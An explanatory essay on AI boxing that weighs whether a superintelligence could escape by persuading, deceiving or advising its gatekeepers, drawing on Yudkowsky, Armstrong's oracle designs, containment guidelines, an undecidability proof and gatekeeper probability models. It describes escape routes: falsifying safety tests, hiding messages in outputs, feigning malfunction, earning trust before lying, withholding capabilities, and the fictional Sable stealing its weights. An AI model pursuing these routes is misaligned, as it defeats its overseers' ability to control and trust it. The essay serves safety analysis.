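# Could a superintelligent AI escape by persuading or deceiving its human gatekeepers?

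## What a boxed AI is and what its gatekeepers do

AI boxing is the proposal to keep a dangerous artificial intelligence safe by letting it act on the world only through a few channels that people control. The main objection is that the AI could convince those people to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, presented both the proposal and the objection in a short dialogue on his website in 2002. One speaker suggests running the AI on sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its original programmers, who would let it out only once they were convinced it was safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that "Humans are not secure" and a much more intelligent AI would convince the programmers to let it out, however good the hardware.

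The first speaker disagrees, arguing that a person can always say no, and can't imagine anything the AI could say to change that. The second answers that the AI would make the person want to let it out, and offers a bet. They will talk in a private chat for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other the guard, and the AI player will pay $10 if the guard doesn't let the AI out. Yudkowsky played this game against two real opponents in 2002 and won both times.

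The dispute is older than the dialogue. In *The Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described the engineer Eric Drexler as holding that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, two years of the prisoners' thinking take about one minute of their captors' time. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Vinge's argument rested on the prisoner's speed and usefulness, while Yudkowsky focused on the guard's state of mind and proposed a way to test the argument.

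### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI much better than any human at nearly all mental tasks, including understanding and influencing people. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Yudkowsky uses "transhuman AI" in his dialogue to mean much the same thing.

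Because influencing people is on the list, the definition implies that a superintelligence would be more persuasive than the best human persuader. It doesn't specify how much more persuasive, or whether any amount of skill could move a person who has decided to refuse. An AI may also become superhuman at some skills before others. One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, guesses that superhuman mathematics will come long before superhuman persuasion, because evolution shaped the human mind much more for persuading others than for mathematics. The commenter then doubts this guess because language models already argue so well.

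People box an AI because they fear that it may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, defines misalignment by behaviour, as an AI's propensity to act in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The possible results it lists include false information and the concealment of undesirable actions. Both make a gatekeeper's job harder, because a gatekeeper has to judge the AI partly by what it says and does.

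A box is any arrangement that cuts an AI off from the world except through a few controlled channels. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, use "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. One strict kind of boxed system is an oracle AI, which acts only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle with a single output channel and point out that even if the box is perfect, the AI can still affect the world through its answers. That last channel is easy to close, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), say that an AI whose computers were buried in a dozen metres of concrete, with nobody allowed near them, would be safe but useless.

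A gatekeeper is a person who can release a boxed AI, or who carries its output into the world. Gatekeepers don't need formal authority over the AI. An engineer who builds a machine from the AI's design is a gatekeeper, even if she has no key to the server room and no say in the AI's future. Yudkowsky remarks that where security is lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone. Babcock and colleagues want developers to look for channels through which an AI could leave messages for untrained staff. A project may therefore have many more gatekeepers than its managers would count.

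Release means any human act that gives the AI influence outside the box, whether or not the person realizes it has that effect. Connecting the AI to the internet is a release, and so is building a device the AI designed.

In the original proposal, the programmers in the dialogue plan to keep the AI sealed until they are convinced that it is safe, so convincing them is the intended way out. An AI that really was safe would also try to convince them, with true statements and sound arguments, so the gatekeepers may hear the same case from a safe AI and a dangerous one. "Persuasion" here therefore means any change in what someone believes, wants or does that comes from communicating with them, honestly or not.

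A box can still be useful. Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), calls oracles "strictly safer" than AIs that are free to act, and adds that developers can take many other precautions as well. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a tool for testing an AI while researchers work on its goals, but agree with the sceptics that it is not a long-term solution. Yudkowsky and Soares now find the idea "rather quaint", since AI companies make every effort to connect their systems to the internet. But someone at those companies still decides when to release a new model, and that person is a gatekeeper in the sense used here.

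### Three routes past a gatekeeper

In a knowing release, the person understands that they are freeing a possibly dangerous AI and does it anyway. A gatekeeper whose daughter has cancer might open the box for an AI that promises a cure. An AI could also get a knowing release through bribery or blackmail, both of which Armstrong and O'Rourke list as ways an oracle might get more control. The first speaker in the dialogue is thinking of knowing release when he says that he can always refuse. Yudkowsky's game tests only this kind of release, because under its rules the AI player doesn't win by tricking the guard into typing the words of release or by getting the guard to accept a dangerous blueprint.

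In a deceived release, the gatekeeper falsely believes either that some act is harmless or that the AI is safe. In an example on Yudkowsky's page, the gatekeeper grants the AI "input-only access" to the internet, thinking that it will only be able to read web pages. But a computer has to send a request to another computer to read a page, and if the AI can choose the wording of the request, it can send messages out. Babcock and colleagues expect that an unsafe AI would also have reason to falsify the tests and monitoring that its researchers rely on. The researchers would then open the box on purpose, believing they had carefully checked that the AI was safe.

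A lie of this sort doesn't require great eloquence if the AI has already earned trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right again and again, including times when the politician overruled it, with serious consequences. The AI then reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The claim is false, but the AI makes it in the same helpful tone as its earlier surprising claims that were true, and the politician has no special reason to check this one.

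The remaining escape route is useful advice, which doesn't require the AI to talk the gatekeeper into anything. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may speak only to one person, Alice. People want it to provide technology that no human could invent, so Alice's job is to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. At that point, they write, the AI has arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" Even if Alice is honest, stubborn and superbly trained, she would have to understand the invention to know what else it does besides its stated purpose, and people asked the AI for it because no human could have come up with it. Vinge's prisoner gets out of the house in the same way.

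Real cases could combine these routes. If the AI tells Alice that a device has only one function when it has two, it has deceived her as well as advised her. The routes are still worth separating because a defence against one may not work against another. A firm resolve to refuse protects against a knowing release, but it doesn't help Alice, who is there to accept the AI's advice. Independent tests can expose a deception if the AI can't tamper with them or guess what they check for. Gatekeepers can guard against escape through useful advice by trying to understand what they are building before they build it, or by accepting only answers simple enough to check, but either choice gives up some of what they wanted the AI for.

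### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who say a superintelligence could talk its way out may mean either of two things, and the evidence for them is very different.

The strong claim is that the AI could persuade anyone, however determined. Yudkowsky, whose game is about this claim, states it as the belief that a transhuman AI can "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and calls it a "very strong claim". Armstrong and O'Rourke build something like it into a mathematical model. Their oracle chooses one output from a list, and they assume that at least one of those outputs eventually leads to release. An oracle that values escape above everything else will pick that output. They adopt the assumption as the worst case that a safe design should survive, and don't argue that it is true of real people. For the strong claim to hold for a particular gatekeeper, there would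 have to be a sequence of messages that persuades that person, and the AI would have to find it in the time allowed, without first trying others that reveal its intent.

People who reject the strong claim often do so because they can't imagine what the AI could say. Yudkowsky responds in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, their brains have searched and not yet found one, which doesn't mean they can't be convinced. He is right that failing to imagine a winning argument is poor evidence that none exists, especially if the opponent is much better at searching for one. But this only removes a reason for rejecting the claim. It gives no reason to think that every person can be convinced, and someone who plans to ignore all arguments may not need to have imagined them.

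The weak claim, which requires much less of the AI, is that a superintelligence could win over at least one of the people within its reach. People differ in how lonely, ambitious, frightened or trusting they are, and the AI can ignore the most stubborn if it can persuade someone else. *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes an AI that spreads its efforts over many people and then concentrates on those who respond. The weak claim also covers the night janitor, who matters as much as anyone to the safety of an actual box. Yudkowsky excludes him from the game because his giving in would not show what a determined and well-informed guard would do.

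Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They say readers often mistake this claim for their main argument, which is about Alice and does not depend on it.

The number of gatekeepers matters much more to the weak claim than to the strong one. If a superintelligence could win over anyone, adding gatekeepers would do little more than slow it down, because it could persuade them one after another. If it could win over only some people, the risk depends on how many gatekeepers there are and what each can do alone. Suppose one person in fifty would give way. A single gatekeeper picked at random would probably hold out, but among two hundred employees, about four would give way. If any one gatekeeper can release the AI, any of those four could let it out, and each new employee makes the box less safe. If release needs everyone's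 consent, the four can't release it on their own, and each new employee is one more person who might refuse.

That second result depends on the gatekeepers failing separately. If one forged test result would fool them all, they fail together (a correlated failure), and the extra signatures add little protection. The official rule may also differ from what the gatekeepers are physically able to do. Yudkowsky suggests a variant for future games in which a committee has an all-must-agree rule, but the hardware lets any one member free the AI alone. The AI can speak to any member in secret, but that member may report the conversation to the others, truthfully or falsely, so an AI that approaches the wrong person first may lose its chance with everyone else.

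### The kinds of evidence

No superintelligence exists yet, so all of the evidence is indirect. Theoretical arguments describe what would follow if an AI were intelligent enough, but they rest on assumptions about the humans. Armstrong and O'Rourke say it isn't clear how easy it is to manipulate people through answers. Probability models show how the odds of escape change with the number of gatekeepers, but they take each person's chance of giving way as an input. Role-play trials test a real person as the guard, but another person plays the AI. Yudkowsky, who won his first three games and lost the next two, calls the results of such tests "strictly anecdotal evidence".

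Controlled experiments test real AI systems on large numbers of people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, reports experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive in text than expert humans. But the people in those experiments were discussing policy issues and donations to charity, and weren't guarding anything. Cases from ordinary life have the real stakes that experiments lack, but they can't be used to estimate how often people give in, because people who simply close the chat window don't make the news. The practice of AI companies shows who decides on a release and what information they have, which is better evidence of how many gatekeepers there are than of how strong-willed they are.

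Successes in this evidence are more informative than failures. If a human player or a present-day model can win over a gatekeeper, a superintelligence, which is by definition better at influencing people, presumably could too under the same conditions. If the human or model fails, that shows only that the gatekeeper can resist a weaker persuader.

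## The theoretical case that a useful AI cannot be contained

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about Alice, which they make in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that has no effect on the world is safe, but it is also useless.
2. The people who build a superintelligence want it to have large effects, such as curing cancer or supplying technology that no human could invent.
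3. To get those effects, someone outside the box has to carry out steps that she doesn't fully understand.
4. A person who does this is serving as the AI's hands, and nobody can make hands that work only for good purposes.
5. So an AI that is useful enough to be worth building is no longer safely boxed.

The authors think people might one day build a superintelligence that wants good outcomes, but they rule out getting good outcomes from a misaligned one by keeping it in a box.

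The Alice argument is separate from the claim that an AI could manipulate any gatekeeper, although according to the paper people often confuse the two. Finding a guard whom no AI could persuade would not affect the Alice argument. A way to check the AI's designs without understanding them would weaken it, but the AI might still be able to persuade a guard to let it out.

Adding gatekeepers does little to help Alice. If fifty people must approve a machine before she may build it, but none of them can tell what else it does, their approval is no better than one person's. They can't reject everything they don't understand, because the AI would then be safe but useless. Another gatekeeper helps only if she can judge the output, perhaps because she knows some chemistry that the others don't.

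### Whether anyone would use a box

The supplement also claims, more bluntly, that developers won't box their AIs in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies train AIs on computers with internet connections, let them run code under restrictions that regularly fail, and build them into products that read people's email. They cite researchers who in 2024 found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which let an attacker run code remotely, in 11 software frameworks built around language models. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute all this to money and competition, because an AI with more access earns more and a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose out to a more reckless one.

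Scott Alexander, a blogger who thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than they do, agrees with them here. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he recalls that around 2005 people argued nobody would be stupid enough to let an AI use the internet, and the answers involved beautiful and complicated hacks. Now, he writes, "the only reasonable response is 'lol'."

Containment researchers had anticipated the problem. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) sorted containment measures by how much they burden the developer. A light measure is about as burdensome as using a software library, while a heavy one severely limits what the AI can do or how easily people can work on it. They thought that restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to release it, but they classed this as a heavy measure. In their guidelines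 a year later, Babcock and colleagues added that developers who used heavy containment would fall behind in a race with others.

This is a prediction about how companies behave, and a law or a frightening accident could change their behaviour. It also gives no reason to think that a box would fail if someone used one. The argument for that depends on Alice.

In the book's takeover story, the people around the AI matter more as workers and customers than as guards. A company called Galvanic trains the AI, Sable, not to escape, using half a dozen tricks that worked on earlier models. But Sable comes to think in something like a language of its own, and a trick that should have raised an alarm fails. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem still unsolved when the book came out, but it withholds the proof to avoid attention. When Galvanic makes a smaller version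 of the model, copies of Sable break into the company's systems and replace that version with one of their own. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video version of the story, includes several of the key passages.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review on the website Lawfare, outlines the rest. Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. In this outline, Sable can escape without anyone agreeing to release it, as long as staff miss what it is doing.

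People become useful to the AI again once it has escaped. In another part of the supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a lab somewhere would make suspicious DNA for a high enough price, even if American labs refused. They also suggest that a superintelligence could start its own cult or religion. A technician who took the money would be in much the same position as Alice, and so would a believer, except that the AI would have had to persuade him first.

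### Earlier versions of the dilemma

The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar dilemma from a more hopeful starting point. dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009) describes a 2009 talk in which he proposed creating AI inside simulated worlds that people build and monitor. These worlds would have "no red pills", a reference to the pill that takes a character out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*. Chalmers argued that this was both the most plausible and the safest route to very advanced AI.

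By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulated world was impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe a simulated AI to get anything from it, and observing it lets information out. The observers also control the switch that would give the AI access to the real world. An AI that understood human psychology well enough could behave in ways that made them use the switch, even if nobody exchanged a word with it. Designers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well, because the AI can exploit only what it knows or can guess about people. Chalmers still favoured simulated worlds for early systems, as a way to study them before they became too capable. Unlike the Alice argument, his requires the AI to be a superb psychologist.

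According to Babcock and colleagues, keeping information from an AI would mean withholding, for example, personal details about the researchers and books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship. But a popular plan for making AIs safe is to teach them what people value, and that knowledge would also help them manipulate people. Experts also disagree about how much an AI could work out from limited data. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligence could learn much about how the world works from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that learning takes a great deal of gradual observation. This disagreement matters little for language models, since developers train them on trillions of words that people wrote.

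In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a study of oracle AIs. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite it for the ways an oracle's answers might lead to its release. In one of these, which is close to the Alice argument, the oracle gives answers that subtly change the world until someone lets it out.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), classes boxing as a form of capability control, which limits what an AI is able to do. Other forms include running the AI on inferior hardware and setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. The alternative is to shape the AI's motives so that it doesn't want to do harm. Bostrom argued that even restricting the AI to a minimal communication channel can't fully guarantee safety. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy,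 2020) reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure.

Babcock and colleagues wanted a box for testing AI, and a temporary one may be enough for that. Testing partly avoids the Alice argument, because the useful output is knowledge about the AI and nobody has to build anything the AI designed. But a test meant to check whether an AI is safe could itself give the AI a chance to escape. In one of their examples, an AI learns to play Super Mario Brothers and tries to get the highest score it can. Human players have already found bugs that let them run any code they like on the game console, and the AI could use one to set its score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the game can store. It might then find another bug, break into the computer that runs the game and discover the internet.

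### What the undecidability theorem proves

Alfonseca and colleagues offered a mathematical proof that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence. They start from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

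The paper describes a hypothetical procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that takes a program *R* and its input *D*, which may be as complicated as the state of the world. It returns "true" if running the program would harm humans and "false" if it wouldn't. A second procedure, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the program if the answer is "true" and lets it run otherwise. The paper calls the AI containable if Control always works.

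To show that Harm can't exist, take any program *T* with any input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, runs a routine that harms people. This program does harm exactly when *T* halts, so anyone who had Harm could use it on this program to learn whether *T* halts. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be unsolvable.

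This covers programs in general. The argument about superintelligence also assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and has at least one way to harm humans.

The proof is sound, and it is a special case of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. But it doesn't show that any particular AI is impossible to contain. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, explains why. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but a developer needs to know about only one. Anyone can verify that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops will do just that. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, which would remove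 the assumption that connects the theorem to superintelligence. CSER also notes that a person with pencil and paper can in principle simulate any program, and we hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

The proof's definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires stopping every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. A filter that blocks every program it can't prove safe would never let a harmful one run. The theorem implies only that such a filter will sometimes block a harmless program. This is a milder version of the safe-but-useless dilemma, since the proof doesn't establish how much usefulness would be lost.

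Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe such a filter in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They take any model that is certain to finish its computation and add a judge, a program that checks the input and output and either approves or rejects. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless dummy answer instead. The combined system therefore never produces anything the judge would reject, regardless of what happens inside the model. The guarantee can fail if developers run the model in a loop, as they do to make an AI agent, without forcing the loop to end.

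Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. This brings back Alice's problem, because if nobody can recognise a harmful invention, nobody can write a program to do it.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people handle undecidable problems in practice by using approximate answers, though they say the error rate can at best be made as small as anyone likes, never zero. In the first version of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they observed that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubted that a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, but admitted that computability theory can't be used to settle the question. Yampolskiy rejects any error rate because he thinks safety can't be partial when human existence is at stake. His objection is a view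 about how much risk people should accept, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Outputs that people can check

If the theorem doesn't settle the matter, the Alice argument depends on its own premises. Its most doubtful step is the inference that if Alice doesn't understand something, she can't know whether it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares support this step by arguing that people would have about as much luck checking a superintelligence's invention as they would checking a machine from an advanced alien race that had a powerful incentive to trick them.

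Mathematical proofs are the best counterexample. An AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. Nobody has to trust the AI or even follow the reasoning. An invalid proof fails however persuasive the AI is, so the number of gatekeepers makes little difference.

Engineers use related methods, known as formal verification, to prove that software meets its specification. CSER gives the example of an operating system, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling. An AI could in principle supply a program with a proof that it is correct, but the proof would cover only what people thought to put in the specification. Alice needs to know that an invention does what it is supposed to do and nothing else, and "nothing else" is very hard to specify for a drug or a physical machine. Alfonseca and colleagues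 think these methods are unusable for problems as large as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which are the kind of problems people want a superintelligence to solve.

A file can also be dangerous in itself. Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI asked for images might hide messages in them or exploit a flaw in the software that displays them. A proof could likewise contain an attack on the proof checker, so developers would want to run the checker in a box too.

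A more general reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that checking is usually easier than inventing. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be extremely hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. Doctors can test in a trial whether a drug shrinks tumours without knowing how it works. The conclusion in the Alice argument that no human can check something therefore doesn't follow from the fact that no human could have invented it.

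Unlike a pair of factors, though, a drug may have hidden side effects. A trial reveals only the effects that researchers measure and that appear before they stop measuring, so a misaligned AI could design the drug to cause harm that the trial would miss. Most safety checks look for mistakes, but these would have to find a flaw that a more intelligent designer had hidden on purpose. Extra gatekeepers do help here if they check in different ways and any one of them can stop the project, because the AI then has to get past every test.

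Yudkowsky and Soares are especially pessimistic about asking an AI to help with AI safety. Kraus reports that, in the book's online resources, they claim humans can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. Kraus finds this rather bold. He thinks it is hard to rule out that near-future AIs will be capable enough to offer useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. If so, people would get valuable work from AIs less dangerous than the one in the Alice argument.

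### Armstrong's two oracle designs

Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that Alice may be easy to fool. They try to design an oracle that has no reason to fool her, or that can't say enough to do it. They still assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release.

The counterfactual oracle is their way of removing the reason. It works in four steps:

1. People ask about something that they will be able to measure later, such as a company's stock price in three months.
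2. The oracle answers, and chance decides whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people do see it, but the oracle shuts down first with a reward of zero.
4. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which the authors call an erasure. It then waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

In symbols, the reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*). Here *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value, and *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. The answer affects the reward only if nobody reads it, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen in that case. It gains nothing from an answer that would persuade Alice to open the box, because whenever Alice reads an answer, the reward is already fixed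 at zero.

In a test of the idea, a small neural network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Predictions that people saw partly fulfilled themselves, because the company then made 70% of what it would have made anyway, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, it made 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for those that people read. So the network learned to answer the question it was trained on, how much a company would make if nobody saw the prediction, which is slightly different from what investors would want to know.

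The design has other limits. The oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if people actually test the treatment whenever its answer is erased. They also must not then ask another oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and take the second one's readers into account. The automatic scoring system must also be secure against manipulation.

The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged to be safe, which in the extreme case are just "yes" and "no". For longer answers, developers could estimate the length of the shortest message that might be dangerous and allow only shorter ones. The oracle must also optimize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together.

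Two oracles could do the same thing together. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't check the first half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The safe way is to check the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before asking the other.

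A low-bandwidth oracle could still be quite useful. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle is given a list of research projects and picks the one most likely to succeed. People fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. If humans wrote all the proposals, Alice never has to carry out a step that no human understands. Yudkowsky and Soares leave a gap in their argument by going from an AI that has no effect to one that supplies miraculous technology, without considering the uses in between. They could reply that developers will want the miraculous technology. That is probably true, but then the case against boxing depends on what developers want as well as on what is possible.

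A more basic objection to the counterfactual oracle is that it works only if the oracle wants the reward its designers set. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers have this much control. In Kraus's summary, they hold that developers grow AIs by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, and that the resulting AI may have strange goals that nobody chose. An oracle that cared about something in the outside world instead of its score could use every answer that people read to pursue it. The low-bandwidth oracle is less exposed to this problem because even a hostile AI can't do much with a single "yes".

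### Whether escape would mean defeat

Even if a useful AI can't be contained, an escaped one might not defeat humanity. Kraus considers whether it would to be one of three questions the book leaves unsettled, and observes that intelligence is not the same as power. Sable gets past one obstacle after another, but Kraus sees each as a chance to make a takeover harder. Galvanic could have taken warning when Sable began to think in a language its researchers couldn't read. Better security might have stopped Sable from stealing its own weights, and biology labs could tighten their security too. Cheap, fast language models could monitor a more powerful AI by reading its memories and messages.

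Kraus also doubts that an AI could invent self-replicating microscopic factories as easily as Sable does, especially if it were only moderately superhuman. It might have to contend with billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could collude. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

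Kraus's criticism of the story's human characters applies directly to gatekeepers. Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt Sable just as uncritically, and intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus finds this unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world that has had time to get used to AIs as capable as Sable. Even if Alice cannot understand what she is building, other people can notice what happens afterward, and some harms are slow enough to stop.

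Yudkowsky and Soares expect such defences to fail. They write that if people secured the internet and every DNA lab on Earth, a superintelligence would find another channel, most likely one that nobody can anticipate today. Securing more channels can't refute this claim, since people could always have missed one. But Yudkowsky and Soares are inferring the AI's success from its intelligence, and Kraus complains that their book never proves that intelligence leads to success.

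## How the number of gatekeepers changes the odds

A simple probability model illustrates how much the number of gatekeepers could matter if a superintelligence could win over some people but not others. Nobody knows how likely it would be to win over a particular person, so the inputs below are guesses, and how the results change with the inputs matters more than the results themselves.

In a simple starting model, the AI gets one attempt to persuade or deceive each of *n* gatekeepers. Each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no gatekeeper's decision influences another's.

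### The any-one rule and the all-must-agree rule

Under the any-one rule, the AI stays in the box only if every gatekeeper refuses to release it. Each refuses with chance 1 − *p*, so all *n* refuse with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the AI gets out with chance 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even if *p* is only 5%, the chance that the AI gets out is 40% with ten gatekeepers and 99.4% with a hundred.

Under the all-must-agree rule, the AI has to win over every gatekeeper, which happens with probability *p*ⁿ. With the same 5%, the chance of release falls to 0.25% with two gatekeepers and to 0.0125%, or one in 8,000, with three.

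Some organisations would prefer a rule in between, such as a majority vote. If release takes at least *k* votes out of *n*, the chance is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*. For five gatekeepers, the results are:

| Chance of winning over one person | Any one of five | Majority of five | All five |
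|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 99.1% | 59% |

A majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency the members already have. If *p* is 5%, a majority of five is much safer than a single gatekeeper. If *p* is 90%, it is more dangerous, because the AI is more likely to win at least three of five votes than to win over one particular person. Requiring unanimity always lowers the risk in this model, but if *p* is 90%, it would take 44 gatekeepers to bring the chance of release below 1%.

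A committee's safety therefore depends on the AI as much as on the members. Three people who must all agree would let out a weak persuader with a *p* of 5% once in 8,000 tries, but one with a *p* of 90% almost three times in four. Bunn (2004) makes a similar point about armed guards at nuclear sites in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Calling a guard force effective means little without specifying the threat, since a force that can beat three attackers may be hopeless against ten. No one can look up *p* for today's AI systems either, because the persuasion experiments that Clark reports didn't involve guards.

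Real gatekeepers also differ in how persuadable they are. Under the any-one rule, the risk is at least as high as with the most persuadable gatekeeper alone. Under the all-must-agree rule, it is no higher than with the most stubborn one alone. A common worry is that a bigger team will have more persuadable members, but the effect on risk depends on the rule. If a project replaces one excellent guard, whose *p* is 1%, with three ordinary people whose *p* is 20%, the risk rises to 49% when any of them can release the AI. When all three must agree, it falls slightly, to 0.8%.

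Safety engineers draw the same distinction with fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into a large one. An OR gate means that any one of several failures is enough to cause the next, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree of the ways a superintelligence might come to dominate humanity. They assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain.

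Suggested escape routes include persuading or tricking gatekeepers, interacting with the world in ways the designers didn't foresee, and pretending to malfunction so that staff temporarily switch off the containment. Any one of these is enough, so a good committee protects against only part of the danger. The repair crew are gatekeepers too, and any one of them could let the AI out, even though nobody chose that arrangement. If the AI has a 0.0125% chance of getting past the committee and a 1% chance of fooling the repair crew, its overall chance of escape is still about 1%.

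### When one approach works on everyone

The low figures for unanimous committees assume that the members fail separately. Now suppose there is a chance *c* that a single approach works on everybody, such as a forged test result or an argument that no human can resist. Otherwise the AI has to win people over one by one, as before. The chance of release under the all-must-agree rule becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ.

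If *c* is 2% and *p* is 5%, the risk with three gatekeepers is about 2%, roughly 160 times what it would be if they failed independently. With two gatekeepers the risk is 2.2%, so the third makes little difference. Adding more gatekeepers can't reduce the risk below *c*.

Correlation between gatekeepers' reactions can make escape less likely under the any-one rule. If a hundred gatekeepers with a *p* of 5% all reacted in exactly the same way, the AI would have a 5% chance against the whole group, instead of the 99.4% it would have if they reacted independently, because failing with one would mean failing with all. Gatekeepers who think alike therefore make an any-one rule safer but an all-must-agree rule less safe.

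People disagree about how large *c* would be. Tuxedage (2013), who describes playing the AI in Yudkowsky's game in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, doubts that any easy trigger works on everyone. Tuxedage thinks each person may have their own trigger, which the AI player has to find. That would make *c* low even if *p* were high. Others expect that a superintelligence would know general techniques so strong that differences between trained guards would hardly matter, which would make *c* high.

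The disagreement affects which defences are worth having. If the AI needs to learn each person's weakness, a project can protect itself with a gatekeeper the AI doesn't know about, who reads the transcripts but never talks to it. If the same message works on anyone, it could also persuade or deceive that gatekeeper when they read it.

Deception could produce correlated failure without any such message. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* tells the story of a politician and a trusted adviser. The politician doesn't rely on the AI's word alone. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately. A think tank publishes graphs that make the adviser's past suggestions look misguided. Constituents write to demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives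 only the weakest counterarguments. By the time the AI tells its lie, six other sources that trace back to it have already confirmed the lie.

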